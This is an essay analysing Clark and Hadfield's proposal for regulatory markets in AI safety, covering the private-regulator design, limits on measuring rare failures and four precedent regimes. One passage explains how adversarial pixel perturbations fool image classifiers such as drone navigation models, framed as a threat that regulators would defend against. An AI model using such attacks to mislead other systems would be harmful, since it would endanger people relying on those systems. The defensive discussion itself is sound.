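# Clark and Hadfield's "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019): the argument, the design and what became of it

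## The 2019 paper and its argument that governments cannot keep pace with AI

In a regulatory market, firms must buy regulation from one of several competing private regulators that government licenses and oversees. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed such markets for artificial intelligence in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Governments would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would compete to sell AI companies the rules, tests and monitoring to achieve them.

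Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield released "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" on 11 December 2019, a few months after OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 and three years before ChatGPT. Clark worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at the University of Toronto, also listed it among her affiliations. Citations disagree about the year because the preprint server arXiv gave the paper a January 2020 number. Clark and Hadfield also wrote a version with the same title and much the same argument for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics organisation. That version is probably the earlier draft, since they thank the conference's participants for their comments in the December text. The idea began outside AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, a restatement for a law journal, Hadfield and Clark (2026) trace it to chapter 10 of Hadfield's book *Rules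 for a Flat World* (2017), which dealt with the legal needs of a global economy.

Clark and Hadfield both had ties to OpenAI, a company that their scheme would regulate, and they name its safety and policy team as the kind of group that could leave and become a private regulator. They disclose their affiliations on the first page. Still, most of the paper's case rests on the claim that governments are too slow to write detailed rules for AI, and an AI company has its own reasons to favor that claim.

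### The methods of regulation already in use

The proposal builds on methods that regulators know well. Clark and Hadfield count four principal ones and set self-regulation beside them.

| Method | What government fixes | What the firm decides | What brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive regulation | Detailed rules on conduct, technology or process | Very little | Breaking a rule |
| Licensing | Conditions for entering and staying in a market, such as exams or inspections | Whether to apply | Operating without a licence |
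| Performance-based regulation | A result, as a metric or a principle | How to reach it | Missing the result |
| Management-based regulation | A duty to assess risks and plan for them | The content of the plan, sometimes subject to approval | Having no plan, or departing from it |
| Self-regulation | Nothing directly | The rules and their enforcement | Whatever the firm or industry chooses |

A food-safety law is prescriptive if it sets the temperature of a cold store, and performance-based if it caps the share of contaminated batches and lets the company decide how to refrigerate its food.

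Governments have traditionally regulated through prescriptive rules and licensing. Performance-based and management-based regulation spread in recent decades because detailed rules seemed to make firms inefficient and discourage new methods. The hope was that government could set the goal and industry, with its expertise and its interest in cutting costs, would work out how to meet it. Scholars also describe meta-regulation, in which companies and regulators keep revising the required processes and outcomes as they learn from experience. Clark and Hadfield keep the fixed outcome of performance-based regulation but let an independent private regulator, instead of the regulated company, choose the method.

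### Why the authors think governments fall behind

Clark and Hadfield first argue that public bodies work much more slowly than AI research advances, a lag that legal scholars call the pacing problem. They support this mostly with examples rather than measurements. In hearings on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested personal data for political campaigns, members of Congress had shown how little they understood the matter. The self-driving car industry still lacked an effective regulatory regime, and Uber had suspended all its self-driving cars after a crash in 2018.

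Agencies also lack money and engineers. American road-safety officials were designing rules for self-driving vehicles on a public budget, and most people in their field, by Clark and Hadfield's account, had trained in the humanities and social sciences. Such staff turn to the familiar tools of written rules, investigations, prosecutions and fines. Clark and Hadfield expect that monitoring AI will require AI, and someone has to pay engineers to build it.

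Clark and Hadfield's courtroom example is COMPAS, a set of algorithms that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions and that, they write, has well-known problems with racial bias. Defendants struggle to challenge it because litigation is expensive, public defenders are overburdened and have little access to software tools, and trade-secret law and supplier contracts often block scrutiny of the algorithms. This is good evidence of a shortage of money and access, but weaker evidence that governments cannot keep pace with AI, since a legislature could lift the secrecy with an ordinary statute.

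A regulated firm can also outspend the people testing it. Clark and Hadfield point to carmakers that built software to detect an emissions test and adjust the car's performance to pass it. They name Volvo, but their footnote cites an account of the Volkswagen scandal, so the name is almost certainly a mistake. The case shows a private company defeating a public test, but a private regulator that relied on one predictable test would have been just as easy to fool. The case therefore supports investing more in testing, whoever does it.

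National borders add to the difficulty. AI products cross them easily, whereas even an international agreement takes effect through each country's own regulators. Competition then discourages restraint, among companies and among states. A company that slows down to make its system safe risks losing to one that does not, which is a collective action problem of the sort that regulation exists to solve. But governments are in a contest too. China announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030, the United States moved against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and a state in that position may put off regulation to protect its own industry. (The worry applies to regulatory markets as well, since only a government can oblige companies to buy regulation.)

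The obvious alternative is to let the industry regulate itself, and in 2019 it largely did. European law gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them ask search engines to remove irrelevant or obsolete results about them. Governments left the search engines to decide these requests, and in 2016 Google estimated that its internal panels were judging close to 600 a day. Companies also write voluntary standards together through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees rely on corporate employees' time. These bodies have expertise and work across borders. Clark and Hadfield argue that they also behave rather like political assemblies, deciding by vote and consensus, and that the pressure to improve a standard fades once an industry has adopted it.

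Private rules can be binding. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, European clothing retailers set up an accord that made their workplace-safety commitments subject to arbitration and gave union representatives seats on its board. But Clark and Hadfield argue that self-regulation lacks political accountability. Many firms adopt it to avoid legislation, so politics does influence them, but no public authority is formally accountable for the result.

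Clark and Hadfield conclude that a regulatory system for AI must be as smart as the AI it regulates, able to coordinate across nations, and not directed by industry alone. Rules written by a national agency fall short on technical competence and international reach. Self-regulation may do well on both, but it leaves industry in charge.

Clark and Hadfield consider reform inside government under the name of agile governance. Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out products under close supervision, exempt from existing rules, while officials learn what rules they might need. Policy labs bring design methods and data analysis into the civil service. Clark and Hadfield treat both as useful but call public-sector solutions "inevitably limited". Their whole argument depends on that judgement, because a government that could build its own technical capacity would need a market much less.

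### Could governments build the capacity themselves?

Clark and Hadfield compare the roughly $6 billion that the US National Science Foundation spent in 2017 with the $16.5 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on research and development that year. The data are coarse, as they acknowledge, and do not establish whether governments can keep pace with AI. The foundation funds many kinds of science and does not regulate AI companies, while Alphabet's figure covers far more than AI. They add that the foundation believed it provided 83 per cent of all funding for computer science research that year. This cannot be right as stated, because total funding would then have been at most about $7.2 billion, less than half of Alphabet's research budget alone. The percentage presumably refers to public funding.

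A useful comparison would set what agencies spend on designing and enforcing AI rules against what companies spend on meeting or evading them, but the paper gives neither figure. In 2026, Hadfield and Clark come a little closer by citing an estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety, but this figure also measures research.

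Later events support the 2019 paper's claim about speed better than any evidence it could cite at the time, with one large exception, China. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and became law in 2024. Hadfield and Clark report that the technical standards meant to spell out compliance would be ready only in 2026. China's government, by contrast, produced detailed technical requirements in little more than a year. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, and by 2024 a state standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark link this speed to a one-party state's ability to intervene directly in companies, which democracies could not copy,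 and they note that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the systems.

Britain is a closer test, because it is a democracy that set out to hire the engineers. In November 2023 the government founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute to study and test advanced AI. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

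The UK's AI Security Institute has had respectable results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release model tests and recruiting top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Its research also keeps up with the field. In one comparison of hacking ability, the institute found that two recent models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured that gap at six to ten months. The institute is very different from the public bodies described in the 2019 paper, which had few technical staff and little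 but written rules to work with.

But the institute is a research body that makes no rules and has no legal power to demand a model from a company. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The US government reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

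The institute's problem in those 17 days was a lack of legal authority, not of expertise or money. It depended on the goodwill of companies that answer first to another government. This supports the 2019 paper's argument about national regulators and a global technology. It is also a reason to compel companies to cooperate, but not a reason to make the regulator private. Parliament could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a private regulator in London would have met the same refusal unless British law obliged the companies to deal with it.

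Public ownership does not guarantee distance from the industry either. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as intended. The money is for research rather than testing, but the institute also tests OpenAI's models.

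Hadfield and Clark argue that even if governments recruited top engineers, people on the public payroll "would not face the incentives and enjoy the supports needed to innovate". They say governments are not built to take the financial and other risks that new technology requires, whereas venture capitalists can bet on several approaches at once. They base this on Hadfield's 2017 book and do not compare how public and private regulators have performed. Inspect is a difficult case for their argument, because publicly employed engineers built this tool for testing AI and other countries then adopted it.

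Their answer is stronger on scale. About a hundred specialists can examine the leading models from a few companies, but they cannot also work out how to regulate AI in banking, medical devices, hiring and self-driving cars. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, already warn against overstretching its technical staff. If a market can draw more people and money into regulation than an agency can, it is most likely to do so across these many uses.

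Hadfield and Clark also concede part of the objection, accepting that governments would still need more technical experts of their own under a regulatory market, because officials would have to judge whether the private regulators' methods work. Britain would therefore need something like the institute whether or not it licensed a private regulator.

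## How the proposed market works: governments, private regulators and AI companies

The design has three parties: governments, private regulators and targets, which are the companies and organisations that build or deploy AI.

Government first sets the required outcomes for a field of use. An outcome can be a metric, such as an accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, then apply for licences, and each must show that its methods achieve the outcomes. Government licenses several in each field. Every regulated company must sign a contract with one of them, pay its fees and obey its rules, but the company chooses which one and can switch later. Government audits the results. If the companies under a regulator miss the outcomes, government can attach conditions to that regulator's licence, suspend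 it or revoke it.

A private regulator gets its authority partly from its contract with the company it regulates and partly from the state, which authorises it to collect fines and impose requirements. A contract alone would be weak, because the company could decline to renew it. But the company is legally required to have a regulator, so if it leaves one, it must go to another. Clark and Hadfield would also let private regulators order audits, supervise a company's work and withdraw its permission to operate. The retailers' accord in Bangladesh, by contrast, could enforce its safety rules only through contracts.

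### Self-driving cars and banks

If a government capped the accident rate of self-driving cars, a private regulator might require car companies to share data from their vehicles. The regulator could use machine learning to search the data for driving behaviour that raises the risk of a crash. When it found some, it could order the company to assess the risk, or it could build technology that let it change the car's algorithms itself. A rival regulator might reach the same accident rate by different means. The government would track accidents and try to work out whether one regulator's clients were having more than their share.

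In banking, the outcomes might include a minimum level of consumer access to credit and traceable transactions. A private regulator might require banks to use differential privacy when they analyse customer data. This technique adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one customer. The regulator could prescribe the algorithm, or let each bank propose one for the regulator to test. Government would audit random samples of transactions for money laundering.

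The parts of the banking example don't match. Differential privacy does nothing for access to credit, and an audit for money laundering would not detect a leak of customer data. Hadfield gave a better match in a 2020 VentureBeat article, *An AI regulation strategy that could really work*, where she asked how much leakage from a confidential data set is too much. The mismatch is easy to fix, but it matters because a private regulator has a business reason to pursue the outcomes its licence depends on and little reason to spend money on others. The market will therefore probably neglect any harm that the government's chosen outcomes don't cover.

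### How it differs from self-regulation and performance-based regulation

In a regulatory market, Google would handle right-to-be-forgotten requests using procedures or technology from an outside company, which Clark and Hadfield call Search Oversight Inc., instead of its own methods. Private standards bodies could still write rules, but the rules would have to be designed to achieve the outcomes set by the government, and no company in the field could opt out of regulation.

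A regulatory market also differs from performance-based regulation in how government uses the required outcomes. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that government uses them to license and oversee the private regulators, not as compliance standards for the companies, and that a company in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government. A carmaker that obeyed all its regulator's rules and still exceeded the accident ceiling would therefore have done its regulatory duty, while the private regulator would risk losing its licence. This gives the private regulator a strong reason to write rules that work, but it weakens the carmaker's own reason to stay under the ceiling, unless courts can still hold the carmaker liable for crashes.

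Hadfield compares the arrangement with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules, fines brokers and can expel them from the market. But it has no competitors, and the commission approves its rules instead of measuring its results. If the commission shut FINRA down, nobody would be left to do its job. If there were several licensed regulators and one lost its license, its clients could move to the others, which makes the threat to revoke a license more believable.

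### Competition on cost, and the problem of measuring quality

Clark and Hadfield's central claim is that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, meaning how well they achieve public goals. The licence is supposed to hold quality fixed. A private regulator could win clients by keeping accidents below the ceiling for half the usual fee, but it would lose its licence if it cut its fee by inspecting less and let accidents rise. Hadfield's VentureBeat article gives this answer to the worry that private regulators would compete by being more lenient.

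The answer works only if government can measure the outcome. Minor car accidents are common enough that government can soon calculate a usable accident rate for a large fleet. Even so, a private regulator with two or three clients might have a bad record because of one bad carmaker. A new applicant with no clients has no record, so government has to base its first licence on a forecast.

The difficulty grows as failures become rarer. Clark and Hadfield do not quantify this, but a simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a government wants 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 30,000. The government would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure,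 or about 47,000 with one failure.

A run of *n* trials without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. By this rule, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion runs. Current AI safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest with 2,100. If a model gave no harmful answer to any of those 2,100, the result would support only the conclusion that its failure rate was below about 1 in 700.

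These calculations also hold only if the trials resemble real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows that testers cannot guarantee a useful limit in advance for kinds of failure they have not yet seen, unless they make assumptions about how failures are distributed. But the paper offers a method for calculating a limit as test results come in, and a government could write an outcome in that form.

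Running 30,000 trials is feasible for a chatbot or a delivery drone, but nobody can release a dangerous model that many times to measure how often it causes a catastrophe. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, noted the same difficulty in a presentation on high-hazard industries, where regulators struggle to measure events that are rare but very damaging. For such risks, government has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how thoroughly a private regulator tests its clients' models. (Hadfield and Clark's 2026 example, on bioweapon risk, leaves that judgement to a panel of experts.) But this means judging methods, which government was supposed to be able to leave to the market.

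Hadfield replies that governments can evaluate performance even when they don't know the right technology for achieving it. But she also writes that AI lacks an established science for evaluating risks, whereas drug developers know how to run a clinical trial. She expects the market to build that science. If it does, governments will be judging private regulators by measures that those regulators supplied.

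Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that if government could reliably create a public body able to second-guess private regulators' technical judgements, much of the reason for outsourcing would disappear. This objection is hard to answer for rare catastrophes, but it goes too far for frequent, visible harms, because counting crashes is much easier than designing a safe car.

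Clark and Hadfield also loosen their claim later in the paper, describing ways private regulators could compete on quality. They suggest that publicity around government's oversight reports could earn a private regulator a good reputation, and with it a larger share of the market, particularly where consumers prefer safe products. Government might also reward better standards with a period of exclusive access to part of the market. *What are regulatory markets?* (Jankovic, 2020), a summary for Hadfield's institute in Toronto, also lists reputation among the incentives.

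The two positions are compatible if the licence sets a minimum and reputation rewards private regulators for exceeding it. Quality can then vary above the minimum, and a regulated company that cares only about price will look for the regulator that barely passes. Whether reputation counteracts this depends on who bears the risk. Weil argues that customers push for safety when they are in danger themselves, but that much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on third parties. Reputation might therefore protect passengers in a self-driving car fairly well, but do little for people who live under the flight path of someone else's drone.

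### Licences from several governments

A private regulator could hold licences in many countries, each of which would set its own required outcomes. Search Oversight Inc. might regulate Google in most of the countries where Google operates, while a rival did the same for Microsoft's Bing.

Hadfield and Clark work through an example with seven private regulators of facial recognition, all trying to make the technology treat demographic groups comparably. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the data used to train the system, 4 to 6 run statistical tests on its results, and 7 asks jury-like panels to judge test cases. Canada licenses all seven. Japan does not trust the panels and licenses 1 to 6, while the United Arab Emirates does not trust audits of training data and licenses 4 to 7. A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, one that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries,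 and one that hires Regulator 7 needs a second regulator to sell in Japan.

The countries don't have to agree on a standard, and a company can enter several of their markets through one regulator. This spares the company duplicate procedures, but it may still have to adjust its product for each market because countries may set different demographic targets. Poorer countries could rely on checks that richer ones had already paid for. Hadfield also expects a private regulator with licences around the world to be less willing to give in to pressure from a few domestic companies, since it would have more to lose.

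### The expected benefits

Clark and Hadfield hope the market's main benefit will be investment in regulatory technology, meaning the tools and procedures for testing, monitoring and controlling AI. The law would require AI companies to buy regulation, which would guarantee customers for private regulators and so attract investors and engineers.

They hope that some of those engineers would come from the AI companies, which have much of the knowledge about AI's risks. Some staff have already left. Hadfield and Clark give the example of Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that he set up an organisation to promote outside auditing of AI companies' safety and security claims. So safety staff will leave to do this sort of work without a regulatory market,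 but a mandatory market would add a steady income. Hadfield and Clark expect that non-profit testers would then either attract much larger donations or turn into companies and raise capital.

Clark and Hadfield also think that companies would share data more readily with a private regulator than with a government, because they might suspect the government of misusing it. Contracts and intellectual property law already govern how businesses share data with each other. But the government has to audit the private regulators, and Hadfield writes that it could demand whatever data it needed to do so. A company that distrusts the government might therefore still worry that its regulator would have to hand over its data.

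Government's own job might shrink. Instead of regulating 1,000 companies that build AI in some field, it would oversee perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators. These figures are illustrations, and the saving is smaller than they suggest. To audit a private regulator of banks, officials would still have to take samples of transactions from the banks. They would, however, have several regulators' data to compare, and competitors with a motive to report each other's cheating. (The regulators' independence from their paying clients is a separate risk, which Clark and Hadfield acknowledge.)

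### The prototype: protecting commercial drones from adversarial attacks

Clark and Hadfield's most detailed example is a thought experiment about adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input so that an AI model misclassifies it. They reproduce a well-known 2015 case from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an image-recognition model labels a photograph as a panda with about 58 per cent confidence. The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. A person still sees a panda, but the model labels the altered image a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence. Attackers can sometimes do this without access to the model's inner workings, or by altering physical objects in front of a camera. Such an attack could make a drone that navigates by camera misidentify its surroundings.

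For commercial drones, the government regulator might be a national aviation agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or cities, which often regulate ride-sharing. The targets of regulation could be the firms that sell drones, those that fly them or those that supply their AI models. A rule might require anyone selling or using a commercial drone to ensure that its model came from a developer overseen by an approved private regulator. The private regulators would be specialist organisations staffed partly by safety engineers from the AI companies.

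To get a licence, a private regulator would have to meet criteria such as how often drones in use are successfully attacked. Government could add performance audits, case studies and reviews, and might hold contests in which regulators defend models against attack. The frequency of successful attacks is a poor metric by itself, since a low count may only mean that few people tried or that nobody noticed. Even 30,000 flights without incident would prove little, because attackers search for an input that works rather than picking inputs at random. Government would therefore need to mount its own attacks and have people with the skills to do so.

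The private regulator would help its clients train models on adversarial examples, and would use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model resists certain alterations. It would also check each model against hidden test sets, which are collections of attacks that clients never see in advance. Hiding the tests is a sensible response to the emissions scandal, in which carmakers could recognise the test. Adversarial training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its job, so a private regulator could win clients by finding a method that was cheaper or reduced performance less, as long as it still met the government's criteria. The regulator might start with a licence for one class of model and later apply to cover others.

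To keep the market competitive, government could cap each private regulator's share of it. It could also make it easy for clients to switch by requiring a regulator to hand over a departing client's test sets and results. But if a rival can obtain a good hidden test set merely by winning the client, the regulator that built it gets less of the reward, and the scheme depends on regulators wanting to build such things. Handing over only the results would protect the investment better, though the new regulator would have to repeat more of the work.

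Cities could recognise each other's licences. If Los Angeles licensed Regulator A and San Francisco licensed Regulator B, each might accept the other's choice, and a drone company could operate in both cities under either regulator. Regulators would not have to apply twice, but each city would depend on the other's judgement. If one city licensed carelessly, a cheap regulator it let in could sign up clients in both.

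### Two routes to adoption

The direct way to create the market is through legislation. Clark and Hadfield consider drones a convenient place to start because few rules for them existed in 2019. Government would first set up an oversight body, preferably a new one, since the FAA's supervision of Boeing had gone badly. A law would then set the required outcomes, or let the oversight body set them, and authorize that body to license and supervise private regulators. The law would also require drone companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, and would probably override other rules on the same subject. The oversight body would collect data on whether the scheme was working. Government could begin with a pilot.

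Governments may not be ready for such a market. In 2024 Hadfield's former institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, brought together 33 experts to plan how one could start. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the experts concluded that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and a licensing system.

In the second route, drone makers, software developers and delivery companies would form a consortium to take on the government's role temporarily. It would set criteria and invite applicants to act as regulators, including units inside its own member companies, under rules on independence and confidentiality. Successful drone developers would receive a public certificate, which might help their sales. The consortium would commit in advance to a plan for handing its role to a public agency once the approach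 had been shown to work.

This route could start before a legislature acts, and it would produce test methods and data that a later agency could use. Until that agency took over, though, it would be self-regulation with better procedures, because the companies would choose the outcomes, some of the regulators would work for them, and no law would require anyone to take part.

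## Risks the paper concedes, and the record of four earlier systems

Clark and Hadfield concede that a regulatory market can fail if the private regulators stop competing or side with their clients. Nearly all the remedies they propose require government action.

Competition between private regulators requires each one to serve several companies and risk losing some of them to a rival. Clark and Hadfield write that such a market will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Regulators might also collude, one might come to dominate, or high switching costs might keep clients from leaving. The paper would counter these dangers with antitrust law, in addition to the market-share caps and easy switching in its drone example.

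None of these measures increases the number of potential clients. If three companies needed regulating and no regulator could serve more than a third of the market, each regulator would have one client and depend on it completely. The problem is worst for the most advanced AI models, which only a few companies build, and much milder for hiring software or delivery drones.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. It happens in government agencies through lobbying, shared professional networks and reliance on industry for information. In a regulatory market, it can also happen to private regulators, who are paid by the companies they oversee and might help them cheat. Clark and Hadfield's remedy is the government's power over licences. They say this transforms the existing problem, because regulation is only as good as a government's capacity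 and willingness to regulate.

The paper names two more risks and offers no remedy for either. After a well-publicised accident, legislators might start dictating detailed rules, and companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator. Governments might also rely on each other to oversee a regulator licensed in many countries, so that all of them spend too little on oversight.

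Clark and Hadfield then look at four systems in which private bodies already do regulatory work. They treat credit ratings and aircraft certification as failures, but see more promise in medical devices and English legal services.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay. John Moody introduced the letter scale for railroad bonds in 1909, and at first investors paid for the grades. American regulators began to rely on the grades in the 1930s, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds graded below BBB. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of a few approved agencies, and rules on banking, insurance and pensions came to use ratings in similar ways. In the same decade the agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors. Issuers were then paying the same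 firms whose good grades they needed to reach regulated buyers.

Orange County, California, had the highest possible credit rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and Enron's rating stayed high until it went bankrupt in 2001. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage-backed securities went from AAA to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield write that a congressional inquiry put the blame squarely on the rating agencies. That claim is too strong, since the inquiry also blamed financial regulators, bank managers and excessive borrowing.

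The paper's main lesson is about oversight. The SEC approved the credit rating agencies in 1973 without supervising them, and it shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. After the financial crisis, Congress created an Office of Credit Ratings to review every agency each year, but the office's public reports did not name agencies that broke the rules, and the office could not bring cases itself.

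Competition was weak as well. Ten agencies had approval in 2019, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market, and a threat to withdraw their approval was hard to believe because so many financial rules referred to their ratings. Where the agencies did compete, quality could suffer. Clark and Hadfield cite research by Baghai and Becker, who found that S&P lost reputation after errors forced it to withdraw some ratings, then recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This counts against Clark and Hadfield's hope that the better private regulators will gain business through their reputations, since clients who want leniency will favor regulators known for it.

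The SEC has occasionally used its powers. In 2013 it barred Egan-Jones, a small agency, for at least 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as an approved agency, and in 2015 S&P agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. In 2024 six agencies, including Moody's and S&P, paid more than $49 million in penalties for failing to keep staff messages, an offence unrelated to the quality of their ratings.

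A regulatory market might not have done better. Government could have judged the rating agencies by results, comparing each grade with the share of bonds that later defaulted, but defaults bunch together in crises, so a lenient agency can look accurate for years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the work of certifying aircraft. Before 2004 the manufacturer paid the engineers who did this, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the later system, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company, and the company selects and manages the unit's staff.

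Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down, and pilots had not received proper training on it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to press reports that Clark and Hadfield cite, many people at Boeing had noticed safety problems with the software, and their managers had discouraged them from reporting the problems.

Government inspectors had been criticising the FAA's supervision for years. Their review of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 found 45 cases in which the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In the 2014 fiscal year, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who worked on the agency's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them. A 2012 investigation confirmed that FAA managers had overruled agency staff who wanted to remove an administrator of Boeing's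 certification unit.

Clark and Hadfield conclude that independent firms should do this work instead of the manufacturer, and that fees should cover more of its cost so that it depends less on government budgets. They imagine a start-up, spun out of a manufacturer, that would guarantee that new planes are safe and that a typical pilot can learn to fly one within a day. Its engineers would not answer to managers who wanted the plane approved quickly. But Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the start-up would have depended on Boeing for most of its income. Fees also would not have solved the problem in 2012, when the FAA's staff knew enough to act and their managers stopped them.

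Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by giving the FAA a say over the people manufacturers appoint. The FAA also took back the final safety sign-off for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and for each new 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and investigators faulted both Boeing and the FAA's oversight. The FAA capped production of the model but never withdrew Boeing's delegated authority altogether. In 2025 it renewed that authority for three years, and in September it let Boeing sign off some planes again, in alternate weeks.

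### Medical devices

In 1992 regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, the European Union and Japan began trying to agree on one way to regulate medical devices. They had not succeeded by 2011, when a new forum took over with more modest aims. Its Medical Device Single Audit Program leaves each country's rules in place. A manufacturer hires one private auditing organisation, which checks its quality management against the rules of every participating country where it sells. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the resulting report. Officials audit the auditors, partly by watching them at work.

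The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, by which time there were 14 auditing organisations. Clark and Hadfield take this as evidence that countries can share private regulators without first harmonising their laws. They also think the programme is harder to capture, because an auditor that won over one government would still face the others.

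The growth is less impressive than it looks because manufacturers had to join to keep selling all but the lowest-risk devices in Canada, which had announced that it would accept only this programme's certificates for them from January 2019. The auditors also check compliance with government standards, which can be highly prescriptive. They therefore compete to inspect cheaply and have little room to invent better methods of regulation, which is the main thing Clark and Hadfield want from a market.

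Clark and Hadfield said in 2019 that it was too early to judge whether the programme worked, and participation figures cannot show whether it does. An older European arrangement gives some reason for caution. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse for years while the company filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company paid TÜV Rheinland, knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010.

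### Legal services in England and Wales

The system created by the Legal Services Act of 2007 is the closest of the four in structure to a regulatory market. Lawyers in England and Wales had regulated themselves, and an official review in 2001 found that their rules restricted competition. The act created a Legal Services Board, which uses objectives set by Parliament to approve and oversee the bodies that regulate lawyers. Anyone who does certain kinds of legal work, such as appearing in the higher courts, must hold a licence from an approved regulator and pay its fees. Nine regulators had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote.

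New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, and their customers were more satisfied. But the regulators changed little. Several had grown out of the old professional bodies. The largest, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, came from the Law Society. Each regulator oversaw people by professional title, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator had to train for a different profession. Firms could switch more easily, but they made up only about 10 per cent of the market.

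Clark and Hadfield conclude that low switching costs have to be part of the design from the start, and they think Britain could have fixed the problem relatively easily. It may be harder to fix with AI, because a company that had built one regulator's monitoring technology into its own systems would find it expensive to switch to another, increasingly so as the technology became more useful.

The system has since had a serious failure. The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in October 2023 with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. An independent review for the Legal Services Board, published a year later, found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently, and could have stepped in sooner. The board began enforcement proceedings against the authority. The board's response was far more open than the SEC's anonymous summaries, but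 it came after the money had gone, and the board had no rival regulator ready to take over regulating the country's solicitors.

### Who should choose and pay the regulator?

In all four systems the regulated firms pay for their own scrutiny, and in credit ratings and medical devices they also choose who carries it out. Weil's main objection to private regulation of AI is that organisations selected and paid by the developers they certify have a financial reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts the standard cautionary example, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud.

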